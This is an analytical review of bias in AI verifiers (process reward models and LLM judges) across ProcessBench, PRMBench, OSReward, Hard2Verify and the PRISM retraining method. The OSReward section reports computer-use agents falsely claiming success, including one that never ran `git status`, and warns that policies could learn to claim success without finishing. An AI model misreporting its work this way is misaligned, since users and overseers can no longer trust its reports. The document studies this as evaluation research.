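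In ProcessBench, 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with the right final answer still contained an error, as did 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Socratic-PRMBench also draws on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and it relied on final answers and GPT-4o to confirm that its original solutions were correct. On ProcessBench, however, GPT-4o located the first error in only 45.2% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Some of the steps that Socratic-PRMBench labels correct are therefore probably wrong, and a verifier that rejects them will look harsher than it is.

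The task in ProcessBench is to name the first wrong step or to conclude that there is none. For a PRM, the first step whose score falls short of the threshold counts as its answer. (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, still uses this procedure, with a threshold of 0.5.) The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions in which it accepts every step. This differs from the F1 in PRMScore, which combines precision and recall over individual steps. Here a late flag earns no more credit than a missed error.

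Zheng and colleagues chose F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones, to balance excessive criticism against failure to notice errors. A verifier that is right on 95% of correct solutions and 10% of flawed ones has an ordinary average of 52.5% but an F1 of only 18%, and so does a verifier with the reverse results. A verifier that is right on 50% of each has an F1 of 50%. A verifier that accepts every step, or rejects at least one step in every solution, has an F1 of zero.

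Although the formula weights the two halves equally, the task penalizes harshness more than leniency. A verifier that often rejects correct steps will usually reject one before it reaches the real error, so it also fails on flawed solutions. The two invented verifiers in the table of error rates at the start both have J = 0.5. The lenient one accepts 95% of correct steps and 45% of wrong ones, while the harsh one accepts 55% and 5%. Suppose that every solution has six steps, that flawed ones go wrong at step 4, and that the verifiers' errors are independent.

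| | Lenient verifier | Harsh verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted in full | 0.95⁶ = 74% | 0.55⁶ = 3% |
| First error named in flawed solutions | 0.95³ × 0.55 = 47% | 0.55³ × 0.95 = 16% |
| F1 | 57% | 5% |

Harshness lowers a verifier's accuracy on both erroneous and correct solutions, while leniency lowers its accuracy on erroneous solutions but raises it on correct ones. We therefore can't tell from a low ProcessBench F1 which bias a verifier has, and we need to look at the two accuracies separately.

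### Harsh and lenient models on ProcessBench

The table lists results on the easiest dataset and on one of the two hardest. For the open language models, Zheng and colleagues took the majority verdict of eight samples. The last column shows the average of the F1 scores on all four datasets.

| Verifier | GSM8K: flawed / correct | OlympiadBench: flawed / correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% / 6.2% | 32.4% / 1.5% | 5.1 |
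| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7% / 100% | 2.1% / 99.1% | 6.7 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 24.2% / 98.4% | 10.1% / 51.0% | 26.6 |
| Skywork-7B (PRM) | 61.8% / 82.9% | 17.9% / 31.9% | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% / 96.9% | 38.7% / 92.6% | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% / 91.2% | 45.8% / 58.4% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% / 95.3% | 61.4% / 54.6% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% / 97.9% | 80.2% / 95.6% | 87.9 |

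Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B have almost the same average F1 but opposite biases. The Llama model rejects nearly every correct solution, and the Qwen model accepts nearly all of them. Llama's 44.4% on flawed GSM8K solutions may not reflect much skill, because most of the errors there are in the first few steps and a verifier that always names an early step will sometimes be right.

Difficulty also affects how often a verifier accepts correct solutions. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts 98.4% of them on GSM8K but only 51.0% on OlympiadBench, where it also misses about nine in ten errors. On PRMBench it looked very lenient, accepting 95% of correct steps. Solution length helps explain how a PRM can be lenient towards steps and still reject half of all correct solutions. Correct OlympiadBench solutions average 8.7 steps, and a verifier that accepts each correct step with 93% probability will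 accept only about 53% of solutions that long.

Length can't be the whole explanation. A verifier that accepted each correct step 93% of the time would accept only about 69% of correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. So RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B must also accept a larger share of individual steps on easy problems.

### Are reasoning verifiers harsher?

A verifier that reasons at length before deciding has more chances to find a fault, whether or not one exists. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, tested two such PRMs on PRMBench. One is ThinkPRM-7B, a version of the generative PRM by Khalifa and colleagues. The other is GenPRM-7B, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained to reason about each step and check it by writing and running a short program. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores steps without writing anything,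 is included for comparison. J is again calculated from the published rates.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Youden's J | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.36% | 30.66% | 0.26 | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.29% | 50.89% | 0.34 | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.25% | 73.92% | 0.26 | 50.5 |

GenPRM-7B is harsh. It rejects nearly half of all correct steps and accepts about a quarter of the wrong ones. ThinkPRM-7B is still lenient, though less so than the Qwen PRM. GenPRM and the Qwen PRM have the same J, so the 15-point gap between their PRMScores reflects whether they err toward accepting or rejecting steps, not how well they distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

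The prompted reasoning models aren't consistently harsh either. On Socratic-PRMBench, o3-mini and QwQ-32B accept about as many correct steps as GPT-4o and catch more wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview rejects 45% of correct solutions, but o1-mini rejects only 4%. Reasoning seems to make verifiers better at catching errors, and only some of them also make many false rejections.

GenPRM's result on PRMBench is also hard to reconcile with its results on ProcessBench. Zhao and colleagues report that when they averaged several judgements per step, GenPRM-7B outscored a 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on ProcessBench, and a 1.5-billion-parameter GenPRM beat GPT-4o's average F1 of 61.9. Even a verifier that locates every error must accept at least 45% of correct solutions in full to reach 61.9. If GenPRM-7B accepted each correct step independently with a probability of 52%, it would accept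 only 4% of correct five-step solutions in full.

GenPRM's rejections may come in clusters, which would reconcile these results. In its training data, once a step leaves no chance of reaching the right answer, every later step also gets a negative label. PRMBench, however, counts later steps as correct if the inserted error doesn't affect them. In a 13-step solution where only steps 5 and 6 are wrong, a verifier that finds the error at once and then rejects everything after it would reject both wrong steps but accept just 4 of the 11 correct ones, or 36%. It would score as harsh on PRMBench but get full marks on ProcessBench. Agrawal and colleagues don't report GenPRM's errors by position, so we can't tell how much of its harshness arises this way.

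Another possible cause is that Zhao and colleagues wanted a good step to be helpful as well as correct. They labelled a step negative if it reduced the estimated chance of success to less than 80% of its previous value, so a correct step that lowered the chance from 0.60 to 0.45 would be labelled negative. But they then discarded every solution in which these labels disagreed with QwQ-32B's verdicts. This removed about half of the data, probably including many such cases.

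### Harshness that comes from the test setup

Some verifiers look harsh because of the threshold used to turn their scores into verdicts. For Skywork-7B, Zheng and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on GSM8K. When they chose the best threshold for OlympiadBench instead, the share of correct solutions that Skywork accepted rose from 31.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy on flawed solutions also rose slightly, from 17.9% to 18.9%, presumably because the PRM rejected fewer correct steps before the real error. The threshold could also explain Skywork's extreme harshness on Socratic-PRMBench, since Li and colleagues don't describe adjusting it.

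The threshold is a less likely explanation for GenPRM. Khalifa and colleagues found that the scores of generative PRMs tend to be close to 0 or 1, because they come from the probability of a word such as "yes". Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore changes few verdicts.

Prompt wording has a measurable but smaller effect. Khalifa and colleagues saw F1 shift by a few points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, but a change in F1 doesn't show whether the verifier became harsher or more lenient. In *LUCID*, feedback on GPT-5-mini's strictness raised its acceptance rate by about 7 points. GenPRM-7B's acceptance rate for correct steps is 31 points lower than ThinkPRM-7B's, so wording alone could explain the gap only if its effect were much larger than in either of these studies.

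Missing verdicts could account for a gap of that size. Khalifa and colleagues found that untrained reasoning models sometimes solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, repeated themselves endlessly, or ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Suppose a share u of verdicts is unreadable and the evaluation program counts each as a rejection. Then

TPR′ = (1 − u) × TPR

TNR′ = TNR + u × (1 − TNR)

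and J shrinks to (1 − u) × J. If ThinkPRM-7B lost 37% of its verdicts in this way, it would appear to accept 52% of correct steps and reject 69% of wrong ones, which is close to GenPRM's profile. There is no evidence that this happened to GenPRM. But Agrawal and colleagues report neither the prompts they used for the two generative PRMs nor how they treated unreadable output, so it remains a possibility.

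ProcessBench results suggest how large the effect can be. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted only 13.3% of correct OlympiadBench solutions when judged by a single answer per solution, but 99.1% when judged by the majority of eight answers. A harsh verifier should find at least a few errors, but this model located none in the single-answer test. It probably failed to give a readable answer most of the time, although it may also have kept naming the wrong step.

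Even a verifier that follows its instructions can leave some steps without a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues generated ThinkPRM's training examples using a prompt with an instruction to stop after the first incorrect step. A benchmark that scores every step then has to fill in the missing verdicts. Counting them as rejections makes the verifier look harsh, while counting them as acceptances makes the same output look lenient.

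## OSReward: judges of computer-use agents that accept unfinished tasks

The benchmarks so far tested verifiers from 2025 or earlier on mathematics. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer models as judges of computer-use agents, which are models that operate ordinary software for a user. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, writes a short thought and issues an action, such as a click, some typed text or a command. A run can last up to 100 steps.

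Each judge gave one verdict on the whole run, so a false positive here is a failed run that the judge accepted. The judge received the user's instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions from every step, and the last five screenshots. It had to explain its decision briefly and answer "success" or "fail". The prompt included a warning that the agent might wrongly report success.

### Setting the ground truth

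Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions for Windows, Ubuntu, Android and live websites, and about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. A program removed runs spoiled by network failures and similar problems, leaving 1,128 runs.

Three annotators independently reviewed each run, including every screenshot. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and two senior reviewers jointly decided the other 282. The reviewers also dropped 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures.

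This much checking is reasonable because people also accept failed runs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 successful-looking runs from an older benchmark and found that 8 had failed.

Under one unusually strict labelling rule, a run counts as a failure if the agent gives a correct answer without finding or confirming it in the software. The judges' prompt included this rule, but the judges didn't receive the earlier screenshots, so they sometimes had to rely on the agent's account of where an answer came from.

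### Success recall and failure recall

Sun and colleagues call the share of successful runs that a judge accepts its success recall (TPR), and the share of failed runs that it rejects its failure recall (TNR). Each judge can be plotted as a point with these two recalls as its coordinates. A perfect judge sits in the corner where both are 100%, and a judge that accepts everything has a success recall of 100% and a failure recall of 0%. A judge on the diagonal has equal recalls, so it favors neither accepting nor rejecting.

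The table shows ten of the judges, with J calculated from the published recalls. The first three are close to balanced, the next five are lenient, and the last two are harsh.

| Judge | All runs: success / failure recall | J | Hard runs: success / failure recall | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% / 88.9% | 0.80 | 69.8% / 69.7% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% / 87.8% | 0.80 | 66.3% / 67.7% | 0.34 |
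| GPT-5.4 | 87.3% / 87.0% | 0.74 | 62.8% / 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% / 80.3% | 0.78 | 90.7% / 45.5% | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.5% / 79.2% | 0.75 | 83.7% / 42.1% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% / 69.0% | 0.66 | 90.7% / 17.2% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 96.8% / 66.4% | 0.63 | 89.5% / 17.7% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% / 46.3% | 0.46 | 98.8% / 1.5% | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% / 87.2% | 0.68 | 47.7% / 64.6% | 0.12 |
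| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% / 92.2% | 0.65 | 30.2% / 77.3% | 0.08 |

Most of the 27 judges are lenient. For 18 of them, success recall is more than 10 points higher than failure recall, and only GPT-5.2 has a gap that large in the other direction. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o have almost the same J but opposite biases. GPT-4o accepts 31% of failed runs, while GPT-5.2 rejects 27% of successful ones.

Newer models aren't always stricter. Qwen3.5-122B, from 2026, catches slightly fewer failed runs than GPT-4o, from 2024. The strongest 2026 models do much better, though Claude Opus 4.8 still accepts 11% of failed runs and GPT-5.5 accepts 12%.

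### The harder subset

The hard subset in the table contains 86 successful runs and 198 failed ones. The annotators had disagreed on most of these runs. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for this subset and corrected 18 labels.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest accuracy on the subset, 69.7%, but a judge that rejected every run would score the same. Because 70% of the runs are failures, harsh judges have an advantage in accuracy here, whereas lenient ones had it on PRMBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly higher J than GPT-5.5 but lower accuracy, 59.2% against 67.3%.

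Sun and colleagues conclude that leniency increases on hard runs. Harshness increases too, as GPT-5.2 rejects 70% of the hard successes. The default-verdict model of Thakur and colleagues could explain both simply. Under that model, GPT-4o accepts about 90% of the runs it can't judge, both in the full set and in the hard subset. For GPT-5.2, the estimates are 22% in the full set and 25% in the hard subset. On this reading, each judge accepts a similar share of the runs it can't judge in both sets, but hard runs contain more of them. The estimates aren't independent, however, because the full set includes the hard runs, which supply many of its errors.

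For the best judges, nearly all false acceptances come from this subset. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 64 failed runs, and about 60 of them were hard ones that trained people also found difficult. It accepted only about 4 of the other 381 failures. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted about 116 of those 381, or 30%, which looks much more like a general tendency to accept.

### What the judges get wrong

Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong verdicts into six types. Three are false acceptances:

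- The agent stopped short of the goal.
- It acted on the wrong target or did the wrong thing.
- Something went wrong during the run but left no trace in the final screenshots or the agent's closing message.

The other three are false rejections, in which the judge marked a run as failed because it took an unexpected route, included detours, or ended on a screen that didn't confirm success.

Accepting an incomplete task accounts for two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues add that it is every judge's most common error and makes up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. The 48% minimum can't be right for GPT-5.2, which accepted about 45 failed runs and rejected about 119 successful ones, so false acceptances of all three types are only about 28% of its errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they are about 47%, also below the minimum.

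The accompanying chart shows only seven judges, so the 48% may apply only to them. That could also explain why Sun and colleagues report three false acceptances for every false rejection, when the ratio calculated from the recalls of all 27 judges is about 4.5 to one.

The split between false acceptances and false rejections depends only on the human labels. The finer types are less certain because a vision-language model assigned them before people checked them. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the checkers changed a label, and people who see a proposed label may be inclined to keep it. The types also overlap. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file has both done the wrong thing and left the right file unedited.

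### Is missing work harder to notice?

In one published case, the task required the agent to run `git status`. The agent never ran it but wrote as if the task were complete. As with the missing conditions in PRMBench, the record may contain no faulty step for a judge to find.

Studies of other tasks suggest that models are bad at noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what had been removed. The models did poorly, although a simple comparison would have solved the task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes. When a panel checked the judges' candidate findings, it upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses but only 6.1% of the reported omissions. A judge can cite the text that contains a wrong dose but has no text to cite for an omission.

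One possible cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a deleted passage leaves nothing to attend to. Consistent with this, inserting markers where text had been deleted recovered much of the lost performance in *AbsenceBench*. A judge of real work can't insert such markers, because it would already need to know where the gaps are.

But OSReward doesn't show that judges accept failed runs because missing work is harder to notice than wrong work. If most failed runs are incomplete, most accepted failures will be incomplete too, even if judges notice both kinds of failure equally well. Settling this would require comparing the acceptance rate for incomplete runs with the rate for other failures. On the hard subset, judges were more accurate on failures of reasoning and planning, a category that includes stopping too early, than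 on failures of perception or action, which is some evidence against the explanation.

Sun and colleagues favour another explanation, that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same judgement with some randomness did.

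Removing the agent's thoughts lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points, which shows that the text matters but not that it makes judges lenient. If false claims of success were the main problem, removing the thoughts should have helped judges reject failed runs, but Sun and colleagues don't report how failure recall changed. If such claims do make judges lenient, a policy trained on these verdicts could learn to claim success without finishing the task.

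### Changing the lean by training

Combining judges doesn't remove the bias, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge. Longer reasoning added 2.8 points for the weakest judge tested and 0.4 for the strongest.

Training had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 examples labeled by near-unanimous verdicts from several strong judges. They then trained it with GRPO on about 3,100 more runs, most of them failures that looked like successes. Failure recall rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. J rose from 0.59 to 0.73, so the model became better at telling successes from failures as well as less lenient. On the hard subset, J rose from 0.12 to 0.24, which is still low.

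### Judging single steps

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent source of separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong steps. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematically trained annotators found 1,080 correct steps and 780 wrong ones, and all the errors were the models' own. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

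| Verifier | Steps: correct accepted / wrong rejected | J for steps | Solutions: correct accepted / flawed rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% / 78.7% | 0.73 | 85.7% / 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% / 78.6% | 0.67 | 81.0% / 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% / 43.7% | 0.41 | 97.6% / 58.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% / 14.1% | 0.12 | 97.6% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% / 22.1% | 0.12 | 55.6% / 78.0% |
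| Skywork-7B | 51.6% / 25.5% | −0.23 | 17.6% / 95.9% |

All 29 verifiers in the study lean towards accepting steps. The weaker ones accept nearly everything, much as RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B did on PRMBench. Skywork-7B, which was harsh on Socratic-PRMBench, accepts wrong steps more often than correct ones in this study.

Part of this leniency comes from the rule that any step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong, so a verifier that misses one error may also accept several steps that depend on it. When a proof omitted a necessary case, there was no false step to mark, so the annotators marked the conclusion as wrong. In one proof, the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted a case analysis that left out a whole branch.

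GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are lenient towards steps but harsh towards whole solutions, because one rejected step is enough to reject a solution. The judges in OSReward didn't combine step verdicts this way, so for them leniency towards steps doesn't imply leniency towards whole runs, or the reverse.

Two 2026 studies of agents also find leniency towards individual steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models' labels with human labels on 8,509 steps by tool-using agents, and found that the models were significantly biased towards positive labels. They also had trouble telling harmless exploration from errors. *AndroidFlux* (2026) used a pipeline built on Gemini 3 Flash to look for the first error in agents' runs on mobile phones. Depending on the agent being judged, 80% to 95% of the steps the pipeline flagged were real errors, but it found only 38% to 70% of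 the errors.

It is less clear whether the newest models more often accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on whole solutions from Hard2Verify. Their balanced accuracy was between 81% and 86%, but this measure averages TPR and TNR, so it doesn't show which error is more common.

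*VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite bias when models wrote programs to check agents' work instead of judging it directly. The programs from all 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, were harsh, accepting 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejecting 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Most of the valid solutions they failed to accept were explicitly rejected rather than left without a verdict. A program may reject valid work that reaches the goal in a way its author didn't anticipate, whereas a model reading an agent's record can accept a plausible account. Claude Opus 4.8 was close to balanced as a judge in OSReward, so the same model can be harsher or more lenient depending on how it checks the work.

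## PRM800K and PRISM: how training labels produce leniency, and retraining on matched pairs

Many of the open PRMs in these tests accept most wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues call this overcredit bias and trace it partly to training data in which correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. As a remedy, they propose PRISM, a retraining method that compares correct and wrong steps in pairs. Both the explanation and the remedy need checking, because a PRM can be lenient for several reasons, and retraining can make it stricter without making it better at finding errors.

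### Mostly correct steps from mostly wrong solutions

The main example of the imbalance is PRM800K. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it for *Let's Verify Step by Step* by having people label solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. The training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Although 73.1% of the steps are correct, only 14.2% of the solutions are.

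The team deliberately kept the share of correct solutions low because it wanted labels on mistakes that would fool a PRM. In each of ten rounds, it ranked new solutions with its current best PRM and mostly showed labellers high-scoring ones with a wrong final answer.

The share of correct steps is high because labellers stopped at the first bad step in each solution. If a twelve-step solution goes wrong at step 8, the dataset gains seven acceptable steps and one wrong one, and the last four steps get no label.

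The first phase, about 5% of the data, had the opposite pattern. Labellers rated several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from a good one. As a result, 85.1% of these solutions ended correctly, but only 58.6% of the labelled steps were correct. The balance of labels therefore depends heavily on how they are collected. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that correct examples are also easier to collect, but that can't explain the pattern in PRM800K, because its team looked for wrong solutions.

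Most of the other 26.9% of steps must carry PRM800K's third label, "neutral", because wrong steps can make up only around a tenth of all labels. The dataset has 75,000 solutions, and each wrong one contains about one wrong step.

Under PRM800K's labelling instructions, a step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check but didn't advance the solution. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive. Counted this way, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by roughly 9 to 1. A PRM trained on these labels will also tend to accept true but redundant steps, and PRMBench counts accepting them as a false positive.

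### What cross-entropy learns from unequal labels

Developers usually train PRMs with a loss called cross-entropy, which treats every step separately:

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Here r is the PRM's score, and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If the PRM can't distinguish between the steps in a group, it gives them all the same score. When a share q of those steps is correct, their average loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is lowest when r = q. Ideally, then, a step's score equals the share of correct steps among all those the PRM can't distinguish from it.

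That share depends on the evidence in the step and on how common correct steps are overall. In terms of odds,

odds that the step is correct = prior odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength of the evidence is how much more common the step's features are among correct steps than among wrong ones. In PRM800K the prior odds are 0.731/0.269, or about 2.7 to 1. Now take a step whose features are twice as common among wrong steps. Its odds are 2.7 × ½ ≈ 1.36, which is a probability of about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.5 the PRM accepts this step, although the evidence is 2 to 1 against it. If neutral steps count as correct, the same step gets about 0.82.

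A step with no evidence for or against it gets a score of 0.73, so the PRM accepts it by default. The PRM rejects a step only if the evidence against it is stronger than 2.7 to 1.

Accepting such steps can be reasonable. The score is well calibrated for data with this mix of steps, so about 58 of every 100 steps that score 0.58 are correct, and accepting them all causes fewer errors than rejecting them all. The PRM looks lenient because FPR is calculated only from the wrong steps. Someone who worries more about false acceptances can raise the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.73 would cancel the prior odds exactly, so the PRM would accept a step only if the evidence favoured its being correct.

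The prior multiplies the odds of every step by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the steps rank. The imbalance is therefore a good explanation of why a PRM leans towards acceptance, but not of why it is bad at telling correct steps from wrong ones. It could still hurt that ability indirectly, since a PRM trained on few wrong steps has less chance to learn what errors look like. PRM800K partly makes up for this because its wrong steps come from wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing such solutions made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

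### Labels made by sampling continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many PRMs learn from automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels a step by having a solver model finish the solution N times from that step. The "hard" label marks the step correct if any of the N attempts reaches the known answer, while the "soft" label records the share of attempts that do.

If the solver succeeds with probability p from a given step, a hard label is positive with probability

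1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 8 and p = 0.1, this is 57%, so a wrong step is more likely than not to get a positive label even if the solver recovers from it only one time in ten. But if the problem is so hard that the solver succeeds only one time in ten after a correct step, that step has a 43% chance of a negative label. The labels therefore tend to shift from harsh to lenient as the solver gets stronger.

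Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and found that 86% of the hard labels were right with N = 4. Accuracy fell at larger N, which they attributed to false positives, as the formula predicts. But they used LLaMA2-70B as the solver in this check, whereas they made their training data with the much smaller LLemma-7B and N = 8. More than half of the solutions in that data were also for MATH problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. The labels that PRMs learned from may therefore be less than 86% accurate.

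Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who develop the Qwen models, measured how training labels affect the finished verifier in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs of the same size on four sets of labels and tested them on ProcessBench. Each pair of figures below gives a PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions, then on correct ones.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K: flawed / correct | Omni-MATH: flawed / correct | Average F1 |
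|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 46.4% / 95.9% | 4.0% / 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, the team's own data | 860,000 | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.1% / 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, same data | 860,000 | 44.0% / 99.0% | 22.3% / 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 53.1% / 95.3% | 29.8% / 86.3% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows make the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions. On Omni-MATH, when a language model's verdicts replaced the sampled labels, the PRM accepted 95.4% of correct solutions, up from 54.4%, and also located more errors. This fits the idea that sampling mislabels correct steps on hard problems. A PRM trained on such labels may give low scores whenever success looks unlikely, which makes it harsh without helping it find the error.

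Math-Shepherd's labels produced an extremely lenient PRM instead. It's less clear why the two sets of sampled labels had such different effects. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher F1 to the larger dataset, but the problems, solutions and solver also differed.

Labels from a language model pass on that model's bias. As a judge on Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-72B locates 36.6% of first errors and accepts 90.9% of correct solutions, and the PRM trained on its verdicts is even more lenient. The PRM trained on human labels performed best despite having the smallest dataset, but it still locates fewer than a third of the errors on Omni-MATH while accepting most correct solutions. Sampling therefore can't be the only source of leniency.

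A more specific test uses solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. The model that wrote such a solution recovered from its error, so a sampled label for the wrong step is especially likely to be positive. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 4.0% of all flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The PRM trained on human labels did almost as well on these solutions as on all flawed ones (28.2% and 29.8%). The same happened on OlympiadBench, where the rates were 4.3% and 7.4% with Math-Shepherd's labels and 31.7% and 35.7% with human labels. This is the strongest evidence that sampled labels teach PRMs to accept errors a solver can recover from.

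The ranking changes in best-of-8 selection, where the team's own sampled labels gave the highest average accuracy, 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for human labels. Best-of-8 checks only the final answer, so labels that predict that answer should help most. But the advantage is small, and all four PRMs did slightly worse than a simple majority vote (66.2%).

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight attempts must succeed before a step counts as correct. Requiring only one, the most lenient rule, worked best, and performance declined as they raised the requirement. A stricter rule would remove some false positives, but it would also label many correct steps on hard problems as incorrect.

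They trained their best PRMs only on solutions where sampling and Qwen2.5-72B agreed on the location of the first error. In their initial test, this filter kept about 40% of the data, and the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of Qwen2.5-72B's labels. They also used the filter to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Agrawal and colleagues later retrained.

The main PRM in the PRISM experiments didn't learn its leniency from PRM800K, which complicates the argument from that dataset. Its own training data may be unbalanced in the same way, since sampling labeled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. But Zhang and colleagues also removed every step after the first error from the training data. PRMBench tests such steps, so some of the PRM's false positives there may occur because it never trained on labels for them.

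### How PRISM trains on pairs

PRISM continues the training of an existing PRM with pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same earlier steps, but one is correct and the other is wrong. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the correct and the wrong step. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. Since every pair has one step of each kind, the prior odds are even. *OC-PRM*, a workshop version of the study that Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *OC-PRM*, presented under that name, used the same approach but called the loss "overcredit contrastive". The idea of training PRMs on pairs is older. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) had already compared a pairwise loss with hard and soft labels.

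Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference between cross-entropy and the pairwise loss with a correct step that scores 0.85 and a wrong one that scores 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the wrong step's score strongly towards 0, which may also lower the correct step's score if the two share most of their reasoning. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between them, since the correct step already scores higher.

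The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores, which is a drawback when the PRM has to accept or reject each step. At a threshold of 0.5, a PRM that scores the steps 0.9 and 0.6 accepts both, while one that scores them 0.4 and 0.1 rejects both. The loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the PRM is lenient or harsh at that threshold.

PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong steps for an earlier point, a method they call temporal lookahead. Suppose a solution starts with x² − 5x + 6 = 0, factors it into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and concludes that x = 2 or x = 3. The conclusion serves as the wrong step at the point where the solver should factor. Temporal lookahead brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. It also avoids the telltale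 wording that a model can leave when it writes errors on purpose, such as the "But wait" in PRMBench.

But the conclusion in this example is true, and its only fault is that it comes too early. A capable solver might well go straight from the equation to its roots. Training on such pairs teaches a PRM about the order of steps as well as their correctness, so it could make the PRM harsher towards solutions that skip steps.

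The last component is a curriculum that orders the pairs from easy to hard, based on the margin r⁺ − r⁻ between the PRM's own scores. Training starts with pairs whose margin is at least 0.5, then moves through three bins of smaller margins, down to 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues discarded pairs with a negative margin because they considered them too difficult to learn from reliably. The bins contain 12,000 of the 26,000 original pairs and 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs after lookahead.

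A negative margin means that the PRM scored the wrong step higher than the correct one, which is the clearest form of the bias PRISM is supposed to fix. Of the 132,000 remaining pairs, 75,000 have margins of 0.5 or more. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the PRM that sorted those pairs already gives the correct step at least 0.5 and the wrong step at most 0.5. More than half of the training pairs therefore contain no clear false positive.

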